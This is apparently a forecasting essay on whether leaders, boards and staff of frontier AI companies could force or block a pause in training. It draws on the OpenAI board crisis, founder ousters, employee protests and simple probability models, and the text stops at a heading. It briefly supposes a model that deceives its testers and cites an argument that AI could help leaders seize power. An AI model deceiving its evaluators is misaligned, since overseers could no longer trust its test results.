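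Better preparation would have made Altman more likely to hear of the plan and organise support before the vote. Each extra interview would have added to that risk, and so would a warning to Microsoft, since Nadella sided with Altman as soon as he knew. The directors kept the plan secret to get through the vote, which left them with almost no allies the following morning.

The witnesses also agree that the board's silence hurt it. Employees wrote that they had repeatedly asked for specific facts and received no evidence, according to Newsio's *Majority of OpenAI employees threaten to quit and join Microsoft* (2023). Nadella, Murati and Shear also asked for reasons. Shear's demand is especially significant because the board had chosen him and he had no obvious loyalty to Altman. A fuller statement might have exposed Murati and Sutskever as sources or invited a lawsuit from Altman, and it might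 not have persuaded anyone, since much of the evidence was second-hand. But without a fuller statement, even people who distrusted Altman had little reason to risk the company for the directors' decision.

Microsoft's part is harder to judge. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he had wanted to stabilise OpenAI. Altman's text messages suggest that Nadella played a more active role. Altman wrote to Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that one proposed arrangement for the board did not work. Nadella later objected to two candidates for the new board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and he suggested another, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined in 2024. According to GeekWire, he testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

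Nadella's offer gave OpenAI employees another place to work. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire them, according to The American Bazaar. The offer was announced publicly before the staff letter, and the signatories cited the announcement. It let more than 700 people threaten to move the company's researchers to a partner that already had chips and access to OpenAI's technology, rather than threaten to look for work separately.

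Employees also had money at stake. A planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman and put the sale in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). The Information reported that the sale was back on track after Altman's return, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of shares or possibly more. If 700 employees had sold $1 billion of shares between them, they would have received an average of about $1.4 million each.

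That is a strong motive, but there is little testimony about it. Most of those who signed the letter never gave evidence, and Sutskever denied having worried about his own shares. Second-hand reports suggest that the threat was partly a bluff. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), Business Insider found that employees had little enthusiasm for Microsoft, which they considered bureaucratic and where they might have lost money. If they were partly bluffing, the directors might have kept more of the staff than the letter implied, though hardly enough to carry on as before.

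Many ordinary employees may well have admired Altman, and hundreds posted messages of support online. Personal loyalty explains the conduct of senior people less well. Murati and Sutskever both thought he had behaved badly, but both signed the letter to bring him back. Sutskever explained that he had not wanted the company destroyed.

The testimony best supports the view that the board acted without preparing its allies or explaining itself, and that Microsoft's offer then made the staff's threat to leave credible. A future board could prepare its allies and explain its decision, but it might still lose because it could not stop a rich partner from offering jobs to all the staff.

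The same lesson applies only partly to a pause. Directors who overruled a leader on one training run would give staff less reason to revolt than if they dismissed him, but they would still have to explain why the delay was justified. If most of the evidence came from one executive, they would also need to know beforehand whether that person would stand by it.

### How investors removed Kalanick and Neumann

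At OpenAI the investors wanted to restore the leader. At Uber and WeWork they forced out founders whose voting rights should have protected them.

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in June 2017 after months of scandal. A former engineer had described sexual harassment at the company, and Waymo, the self-driving car company Google had started, had sued Uber over stolen trade secrets. Five large investors led by the venture capital firm Benchmark sent Kalanick a letter demanding that he resign. They had about 40% of the votes. Kalanick had about 16%, and he had allies who also held shares with extra votes.

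The investors did not have the votes to force Kalanick out easily, but they could put heavy pressure on him to leave. The journalist Mike Isaac later reported that they threatened to make their demand public. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and would have to raise more money and eventually sell shares on the stock market. A public fight between its founder and its main backers would have made both harder. Kalanick gave up his job within a day, but he kept his seat on the board and a disputed right to fill two others. Benchmark sued him over those seats that August, and Uber abolished the extra votes only when the Japanese group SoftBank invested in early 2018.

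Adam Neumann had much stronger rights at WeWork, an office rental company. According to the August 2019 prospectus, his special shares had 20 votes each, and he could replace the directors at will. But the company was losing more than $1 billion a year and needed to sell shares to the public to survive. A $6 billion bank loan also depended on the sale. When investors read in the prospectus about the large losses and Neumann's many deals with the company, they refused to pay anything near SoftBank's January valuation of $47 billion.

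Neumann first cut his votes to ten a share. In late September, several directors and SoftBank, WeWork's largest outside investor, turned against him. He had the power to dismiss the directors, but he could not make investors buy WeWork's shares. He had also borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars from banks against his own stock, so a collapse would have ruined him. He stepped down as chief executive and accepted three votes a share. In October, SoftBank rescued the company and agreed to a package for Neumann worth up to about $1.7 billion.

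In both cases, investors had leverage because the company needed money that only they or similar investors could provide. OpenAI needed skilled work and computing power just as urgently, and employees and Microsoft used their ability to withhold these to support the chief executive. In all three disputes, the side that could deny the company what it needed next won, although it never had the stronger formal rights.

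Two famous defeats are not enough to show how often extra votes fail to protect a founder, because founders who fight off a challenge attract less attention. The pressure that removed Neumann would also have little effect on Zuckerberg, because Meta depends much less on new investors than WeWork did.

Benchmark and SoftBank were protecting the value of their shares. Investors in an AI company might likewise remove a reckless leader after a disaster threatened the company's value, but they would rarely press for a pause before a disaster.

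### How often boards force chief executives out

Boards seldom dismiss chief executives. A 2010 study by the economist Lucian Taylor put the rate at about 2% a year for large American companies from 1970 to 2006. The consultancy PwC found that 17.5% of the world's 2,500 largest public companies changed chief executive in 2018. About a fifth of those changes were forced, so roughly 3.5% of the companies dismissed their leader that year.

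These counts probably miss some dismissals, because companies often describe them as retirements. In 2021 the economists Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen avoided this problem by estimating the share of all departures that would not have happened if the company had performed well, which they put at 38% to 55%. By that measure, boards push out at least about twice as many chief executives as companies officially report.

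Founders of young companies lose their jobs much more often. Wasserman also studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. Four out of five founders who gave up the job did so under pressure. But most of them had sold control to investors, while Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders kept it, so this rate is a poor guide to their risk of removal.

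Poor results were long the most common reason for dismissing chief executives. PwC found that they accounted for about half of forced departures in 2008, while ethical lapses accounted for about a tenth. In 2018, ethical lapses became the leading cause for the first time, at 39%, followed by poor results at 35% and disputes with the board at 13%. PwC had no separate category for safety, and its "ethical lapses" ranged from fraud and sexual misconduct to environmental disasters, so these figures can't show how often chief executives were dismissed for unsafe decisions.

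When boards dismiss a leader over safety, they tend to act after the harm has occurred. Boeing's board removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, nine months after the second of two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in total. By then regulators had grounded the aircraft worldwide and Boeing was losing billions of dollars, so the directors also had financial reasons to act.

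A forecaster can use the annual rates as a starting point. If a board dismisses its chief executive with a probability of 3.5% a year, and the risk is spread evenly, the chance that it does so in any particular six weeks is

3.5% × 6/52 ≈ 0.4%

A dispute over a dangerous model would make a board more likely to dismiss its leader, perhaps many times more likely, but the usual chance is very low. The OpenAI case is not a reason to expect a dismissal whenever directors and a leader disagree about safety.

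### Overruling one decision and keeping the leader

No board of a frontier AI company is publicly known to have overruled its leader on a training run or a release and left him in office. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has declined to say whether the committee has ever delayed a model (see the section on safety rules).

One reason there might be few cases is that a board can learn of a decision only after the company has acted on it. Shivon Zilis, who was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, testified that all the directors were extremely concerned that it had done so without telling them. By the time they could object, the public was using it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness, but Toner's account of learning about the release from Twitter supports her claim that the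 board wasn't told.

Boards could also have vetoed a leader's plans without the public finding out, since outsiders would see only that a model was released late. Directors keep their discussions confidential, and both sides usually have reasons to keep a veto private. The leader would prefer to announce a delay as his own decision, and directors who got what they wanted would gain little by embarrassing him. A leader who expects to lose a vote may also change his plan beforehand, so that even the minutes record no disagreement.

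Lawsuits sometimes reveal such matters, but slowly. The public first saw Murati's text messages and heard the directors' sworn accounts more than two years after the dismissal, and only because Musk sued over a different complaint. A board that quietly delayed a model for a month would probably not prompt a lawsuit of that size.

The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that boards never overrule leaders. Suppose that *n* vetoes have taken place, and that each had a chance *d* of becoming public by now. If they come to light independently of one another, then

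P(no known cases) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If boards had vetoed leaders' decisions five times and each veto had a 10% chance of becoming known, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 59%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 3%. The 10% figure seems closer to the truth for a short delay before a release, and the 50% figure for a long halt that hundreds of employees would notice. So a forecaster can be fairly confident that no board has imposed a long pause on an unwilling leader, but much less confident that no board has made such a leader delay a release by a few weeks.

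## When co-founders and staff have changed a leader's decision

Co-founders and employees usually cannot overrule a leader with a vote, as directors can, but the company needs them to train its models, and they know things about those models that outsiders don't. They can therefore put pressure on a leader by leaving or threatening to leave, and by speaking out inside the company or in public. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and speaking out "voice", and warned that exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about an organisation's faults are often the first to leave.

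Although none of the disputes below was about pausing a model, a forecaster can ask the same questions about them as about a dispute over a pause: what the leader wanted, who objected, what leverage the objectors had, what changed and whether the change lasted.

### Musk's bid for control of OpenAI

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with about 55 employees. Its founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing, and they agreed to set up a for-profit company. Musk, the largest donor, wanted to own a majority of the shares, be chief executive and initially control the board. Under his proposal, he would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each.

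Musk told the jury in 2026 that his majority would soon have shrunk as new investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The terms he proposed give some reason to doubt this. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, he wrote that all but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new one. His four directors could therefore have blocked every addition and kept their four-to-three majority. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract promising to give up control later, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

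On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said they had been afraid to raise this earlier because they might lose Musk as a partner. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until the two men firmly committed to staying.

Musk's leverage was money, and Brockman's notes record him saying that he had supplied 70% of the cash donations. The co-founders and their researchers could leave, and Musk tried to take that leverage away. In October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he asked Brockman and Sutskever to give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for some time, and sign an agreement not to recruit colleagues away. They considered the proposal but never accepted it. In November, Brockman listed quitting to start something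 of their own as their third choice, after a for-profit company with suitable controls and a well-funded nonprofit.

Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. He left in February 2018. OpenAI was able to replace his money, first with other donors and then in 2019 with Microsoft, years before Musk replaced the team by founding a rival AI company in 2023.

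Most of this account comes from Musk's opponents, who published the emails while he was suing them. Altman testified that the co-founders thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence, according to Ruwitch's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk testified that the co-founders had gone back on agreed terms because they wanted as many shares as possible. Brockman asked in his 2017 journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and his stake is now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He and Sutskever may have both feared one man's control and wanted the shares.

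The refusal may have affected how much risk OpenAI would take. AFP's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reported Brockman's testimony that Musk, when he left, told staff there was no point in the "sheep" setting safety rules if the "wolves" ignored them. If Brockman's account is accurate, the co-founders kept out a leader who saw little value in restraint by one company.

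Musk's co-founders at OpenAI denied him control of the company, and he never gained it. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported that the struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive, and in 2023 Sutskever tried and failed to remove Altman. Musk has since obtained the kind of control he wanted at xAI.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone video. Many employees found out about it in February 2018. Google's leaders wanted to keep the contract. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, defended it at a company-wide meeting, and the company described the work as "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

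Employees wrote to Pichai asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration* reported that close to 4,000 employees, about 5% of the workforce, had signed. About a dozen people resigned in May, and more than a thousand AI researchers signed a letter supporting the protest, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*.

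According to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*, Google announced two weeks after the resignations that it would not seek another contract when the current one expired in 2019. In June, Google published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

The publicity could have hurt Google, which was competing for young researchers who might not want to work on drones. The dozen resignations themselves could hardly have hurt a company of its size. Google also gave up little money by conceding. Greene had reportedly told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, and Google could finish the work it had already agreed to do.

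Google returned to military work gradually. In 2022 it won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Google's leaders could withdraw the promise staff had won without asking them, and they did so less than seven years after making it.

### Military contracts in 2026

By 2024 Google was also less tolerant of protest. In April it dismissed about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. A month later nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in which they asked Google to drop its military contracts, without success.

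In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), Alex Turner describes a campaign he began in January 2026, while he was a research scientist there, initially to stop Google from supplying the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but might listen to about ten people who would be hard to replace, or even to one. So he approached Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had criticised the department's immigration agency on Twitter.

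The campaign widened when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots, publicly supported Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner also asked Dean to use his position to stop Google from signing its own deal with the Pentagon, but doubts that Dean did. Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, which Hassabis passed to policy staff. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, but it signed in the spring, and Turner resigned. He admits that readers can't check his descriptions of private conversations.

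On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's contract allows any lawful government purpose. It also includes wording that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, as 凤凰网 reported, citing a BBC investigation. Turner does not consider this wording a real restriction. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI.

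More resignations followed the deal. A Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October the engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind over its current military work, not speculative fears about AI (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Her reasons matter to a forecaster, because people who would resign over a military contract might not resign over a dangerous training run. None of these departures is known to have changed the agreement.

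Staff at OpenAI had slightly more success. In late February dozens of them, with hundreds of Google employees, signed an open letter asking their leaders to keep the two limits that Anthropic was defending. OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Within days Altman conceded that the company had rushed, and added wording against the surveillance of Americans. Customers and the press had also objected, so the change wasn't due to staff alone. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal in March, but OpenAI kept it.

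Google DeepMind employees in Britain are now seeking formal rights. On 12 November two unions asked a government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said that it respected employees' right to decide and had acted in good faith. The union would represent 1,000 to 1,200 people. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. British law obliges an employer to bargain with a recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays, so that right would be negotiated only if Google agreed to discuss it.

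Google's staff faced a harder task in 2026 than in 2018 because the government had just tried to blacklist Anthropic for refusing its terms, and seven other companies were ready to supply the Pentagon if Google did not. A leader who did not want to pause a model could also argue that rivals would carry on anyway.

### The departures that created Anthropic

In 2020 Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped lead the development of GPT-3, then its largest language model. Altman wanted to use Microsoft's money to build larger models and sell access to them. Amodei also favoured larger models, so they disagreed more about who could be trusted to build them than about whether to build them. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that the Microsoft deal was not why he left OpenAI, and that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision.

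His group had unusually strong leverage because it included several of the main contributors to GPT-3 and to the research on scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. The group began to leave in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021.

OpenAI did not visibly slow down after the departures, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in summer 2022 but held it back until March 2023. The dissenters who left could make such decisions themselves at Anthropic, but OpenAI lost people who might have argued for caution.

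The effect on the industry has lasted, but it is hard to say whether it made pauses more likely. Brookings argues that companies founded by dissenters put pressure on the dissenters' former employers by showing that another approach can work. But Anthropic is another strong competitor, and fear of competitors is one of the main reasons leaders give for not pausing.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

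In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had refused and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

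The Vox report appeared days after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, announced they were leaving. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with such provisions and his signature.

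Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. Former employees have criticised the company since then, so the change appears to have lasted. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

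Speaking out worked quickly because the policy was hard to defend in public and easy to abandon. But a leader who refuses to pause a model can give respectable reasons for going ahead, and reversing that decision could set the company back by months.

### What whistleblower law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of large AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

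An employee can take such a report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The law does not protect employees who go to a newspaper, or engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety. Older Californian law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government. Federal rules also forbid secrecy agreements that keep people from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had done this.

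British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, and a contract cannot remove that protection. But the law sets stricter conditions for going to the press, and many employees may not know which disclosures are protected. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, and that colleagues feared reprisals. Google says that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

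These laws protect the person who reports a danger, but they do not make the company stop. A director or official who receives the report would still have to act on it. The laws also generally do not protect an employee who refuses to work on a lawful project, or who thinks a 2% chance of disaster is too high when the chief executive thinks it acceptable.

### How equity affects dissent

Employees who own part of the company lose money if a pause lowers its value. Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI employee, confirmed at the Musk trial that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). If a pause cut the company's value by 5%, a $10 million stake would lose $500,000. Owning shares also gives employees a reason to back a leader whom investors trust, which may have led many to sign the staff letter of November 2023.

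Money can also keep people from raising a concern. In their email to Musk, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They wrote that they had not pressed him on control because they thought their equity was good enough.

But employees who have sold some of their equity can find it easier to dissent, since they no longer need the salary. The worst arrangement for a pause is one in which staff hold valuable shares they have not sold and would lose by leaving or speaking out.

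### Who remains after the critics leave

Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, and one of them, Brockman, was on sabbatical. The founders had left for many reasons, but other senior staff, including Leike, left over safety. When critics leave and the company replaces them with people who know its reputation, later decisions by its leader meet less resistance.

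Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees would oppose a reckless release. Each year 30% of them and 10% of their colleagues leave, and only one in ten of the replacements shares the objectors' view. The number of objectors falls to 154 after one year and to about 97 after three, even though nobody has changed their mind.

A resignation can help by warning outsiders or persuading a regulator to act. But a threat to resign influences the leader most before the employee leaves. An employee who expects a more dangerous decision next year therefore has a reason to stay, though he may keep finding reasons to stay until he no longer objects.

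### Why AI may reduce the staff's power

Leading researchers have had leverage because companies can't easily replace them. According to the Brookings commentary, one technologist said that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The commentary put pay for the best at $5 million or more a year. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire one of that company's founders, Noam Shazeer (Fortune, 2026).

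Even so, Google has kept releasing models despite losing a few star researchers. Shazeer left again in June 2026, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, announced days later that he was joining Anthropic. Dean announced in August that he was leaving to found a start-up, although Pichai had met him and his colleagues several times to try to keep them. Pichai's efforts suggest that Turner was right about how much Google valued Dean, but no public evidence links Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

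Researchers may become easier to replace as AI does more of their work. Sutskever and Brockman anticipated a version of this problem in 2017. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, and they answered that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build artificial general intelligence. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove a check on leaders who seize power, because they would no longer need many people to cooperate. By the same reasoning, AI could help a leader continue a dangerous training run without the cooperation of staff who object.

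Suppose a training run needs 150 of a company's 200 researchers. If 80 refuse to work on it, only 120 are left and the run stops. But if AI does most of the work and any ten researchers can supervise it, the leader can easily find ten who are willing.

The reply is that the few people who remain may be more critical than anyone was before. If the run needs ten particular people, because only they understand the system or hold the necessary access, any one of them can stop it. If each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is

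1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The disagreement is mainly about whether the leader can choose and replace those ten people. If he picks people who each have only a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses falls to about 10%. He probably has some choice, because he controls hiring and access, and AI systems that can do research can also help train replacements. Speaking out is also harder in a small group, because the leader can more easily work out who gave information to a journalist.

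Public letters depend less on staff being scarce. By Clark's count, about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed one in 2026 asking the US government to help pace AI development. Formal rights don't depend on scarcity either. Anthropic's employees may get a vote on one director, and the Brookings commentary suggests that staff at other companies could lobby for a representative on the board. Employees can bargain for such rights most effectively while they are still hard to replace.

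## How to estimate the leader's weight in a pause decision

A forecaster who has studied a leader's beliefs, the board's powers and the staff's leverage can combine them in a short calculation. It should concern one particular pause, such as a six-week halt to a training run after the model has deceived its testers. It needs three probabilities:

- *q* is the chance that the leader wants the pause.
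- *a* is the chance that others reverse a pause the leader wants.
- *b* is the chance that others impose a pause the leader does not want.

The others are directors, co-founders, staff, investors and any parent company. Nobody has measured these probabilities at a frontier AI company, so the values below are illustrative.

### The formula

A pause can happen in two ways. Either the leader wants it and nobody reverses it, or the leader does not want it and others impose it. Adding the two gives

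P(pause) = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

which is the same as b + q(1 − a − b). The leader's weight is the number that multiplies q:

leader's weight = 1 − a − b

Suppose that a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, so the leader's weight is 0.7. If q, the chance that the leader wants a pause, is 0.3, the chance that the company pauses is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. If new evidence raises q to 0.6, the chance of a pause becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. A rise of 30 percentage points in q has raised the chance of a pause by 21 points, which is 0.7 times as much.

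A weight of 1 means the company always does what the leader wants, and a weight of 0 means his wishes make no difference. In the example, the chance of a pause is 10% if the leader would never want one and 80% if he is certain to want one.

If a and b would be the same under two leaders, the formula reduces the replacement test to the weight multiplied by the difference between the leaders' values of q. A leader with a weight of 0.9 hardly matters by that test if his likely successor would want a pause in nearly all the same circumstances.

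People who can overrule a leader raise the chance of a pause above q only if q is less than b/(a + b), which is one third in the example. If the leader is more inclined to pause than that, those people will on balance prevent more pauses than they impose.

### Estimating a and b

Others can change a leader's decision only if they hear of it in time, disagree with it, have the means to change it and use those means. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

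| Step | Reversing a pause (a) | Imposing a pause (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Others hear in time | 100% | 60% |
| They disagree with the leader | 50% | 40% |
| They have the means to prevail | 80% | 70% |
| They use them | 50% | 60% |
| Result | 20% | about 10% |

The first step differs most between stopping a training run and continuing one. Staff soon notice that a run has stopped, but directors may not hear that one has continued despite a warning.

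Research on ordinary companies suggests that boards rarely reject what the chief executive proposes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, studied a year of board minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state owned a large stake. The boards rejected all or part of the chief executive's proposal in 2.5% of decisions, and in 1% of those on business issues. In 99% of cases they had only one option to consider. When one company needed a new strategic partner, the chief executive chose one and told the board afterwards.

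These percentages would be too low as estimates of b, because they include routine decisions that nobody disagreed with. In 63% of meetings, the boards at least once asked for more information, took their own initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal. The companies were also unusual because the government appointed their directors. But a forecaster who sets b at 50% still needs a specific reason to think that a frontier company's board would resist its leader so much more often than these boards did.

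Directors may hesitate to fight a chief executive because doing so can damage their own careers. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) describes Swiss research in which shareholders withheld nearly 20% more votes, on average, from directors who had helped force out a chief executive. The effect lasted three years and seemed to follow only dismissals that suggested the board had failed in its duties. This penalty should matter less to most directors of Anthropic and OpenAI, who owe their seats to a trust or a foundation.

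### Three kinds of company

The table applies the formula to a founder with a voting majority, a founding group with a trust-elected board, and a division of a larger company. The division has two rows because either its head or the parent's chief executive could count as the leader.

| Leader | a | b | Weight | Chance of a pause if q is 0.3 | Chance of a pause if q is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
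| Founder with a voting majority | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 32% | 59% |
| Chief executive from a founding group, with a trust-elected board | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 38% | 56% |
| Head of a division | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 29% | 38% |
| Chief executive of the parent company | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 31% | 52% |

Meta fits the first row because Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes, according to the trading platform Webull. But a and b are still above zero, because staff could refuse to cooperate.

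Anthropic fits the second row, though its values for a and b are the hardest to choose. The trust's directors could order a pause or end one, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's signature is a second source of b. But Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus is unclear about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and Frazier told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. If the other founders and the trust's directors nearly always agree with Amodei, both a and b could be closer to 0.05, and his weight would be about the same as Zuckerberg's.

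Pichai can overrule the head of Google DeepMind, so he has a much higher weight, and his q is more useful for a forecast.

A high weight can make a pause more or less likely, depending on q. With these values, the founder with a voting majority is less likely to pause than the founding group when q is 0.3, and more likely when q is 0.6.

### One decider or seven voters

Suppose a board of seven decides by majority, and each director favours a pause with a chance of 0.3. If one director decides for everyone, the chance of a pause is 30%. If all seven judge independently, the chance that four or more favour a pause is

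35 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7³ + 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7 + 0.3⁷ ≈ 13%

When directors vote independently, the majority favours the more common opinion more often than a single director does. If each of seven directors had a 70% chance of favouring a pause, a majority would favour it 87% of the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet used this property in 1785 to defend majority decisions. Under his jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) restates, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, a larger group does worse. For example, if a model is dangerous and each of seven directors has a 30% chance of recognising this, a majority will recognise it 13% of the time.

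Voters who follow one person lose the benefit of independent judgment. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) calls independence perhaps the hardest of the theorem's assumptions to relax, because a shared influence such as an opinion leader makes votes correlated. The leader could have this influence on a board if he presents the only summary of the test results.

A leader can have a high weight without a majority of followers. The next table assumes that some directors always vote with the leader and that each of the others independently has a 0.3 chance of favouring a pause.

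| Votes the leader controls, including his own | Chance of a pause if he wants one | Chance of a pause if he does not | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 7% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 47% | 3% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 76% | 1% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Anthropic's founders fill three of the seven board seats. If all three followed Amodei and the trust's four directors judged independently, his weight would be 0.75. If the trust's directors always voted together, his weight would be zero, because they could outvote his side. So a forecaster needs to know how often the trust's directors agree with one another as well as how often they agree with him.

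### One approval or several

Many decisions about a model depend on a few signatures instead of a vote. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared organisations in which a project needs one approval with those in which it needs several. If each of two reviewers independently approves a project with probability p, then

P(going ahead if one approval is enough) = p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p)

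P(going ahead if both must approve) = p²

Suppose that each reviewer approves 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones.

| | One approval is enough | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that go ahead | 96% | 64% |
| Dangerous models that go ahead | 36% | 4% |

Requiring both approvals stops most of the dangerous models but also holds back more than a third of the safe ones. Requiring only one lets more of the dangerous models through.

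The two rules differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice depends on whether a model with one approval and one rejection should go ahead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The reviewers will split over about 304 of the safe models and 16 of the dangerous ones. If a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good, releasing all of these does 304 units of good and 1,600 of harm, so the company should require both approvals. If it does only ten times as much harm, the total harm is 160 units, and requiring one approval is better. Companies can therefore agree about how reliable their reviewers are and still disagree about how many approvals to require.

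The rule also changes the leader's weight. Suppose the leader is one of the two reviewers, and the other refuses approval 20% of the time regardless of what the leader wants. If both must approve, the leader can always cause a pause, but when the leader wants to proceed, the other reviewer still forces a pause 20% of the time, so a is 0, b is 0.2 and the weight is 0.8. If one approval is enough, the other reviewer blocks 80% of the pauses the leader wants, and the weight falls to 0.2.

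A second signature may give less protection than p² suggests. In Sah and Stiglitz's analysis, reviewers who choose their own standards are less strict when a second approval is also required, because they know somebody else will check. If each reviewer came to approve 40% of dangerous models instead of 20%, the share that passed both would rise from 4% to 16%. The formula also assumes that reviewers judge independently, as did the earlier calculation for OpenAI's three vetoes.

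### Five companies instead of one

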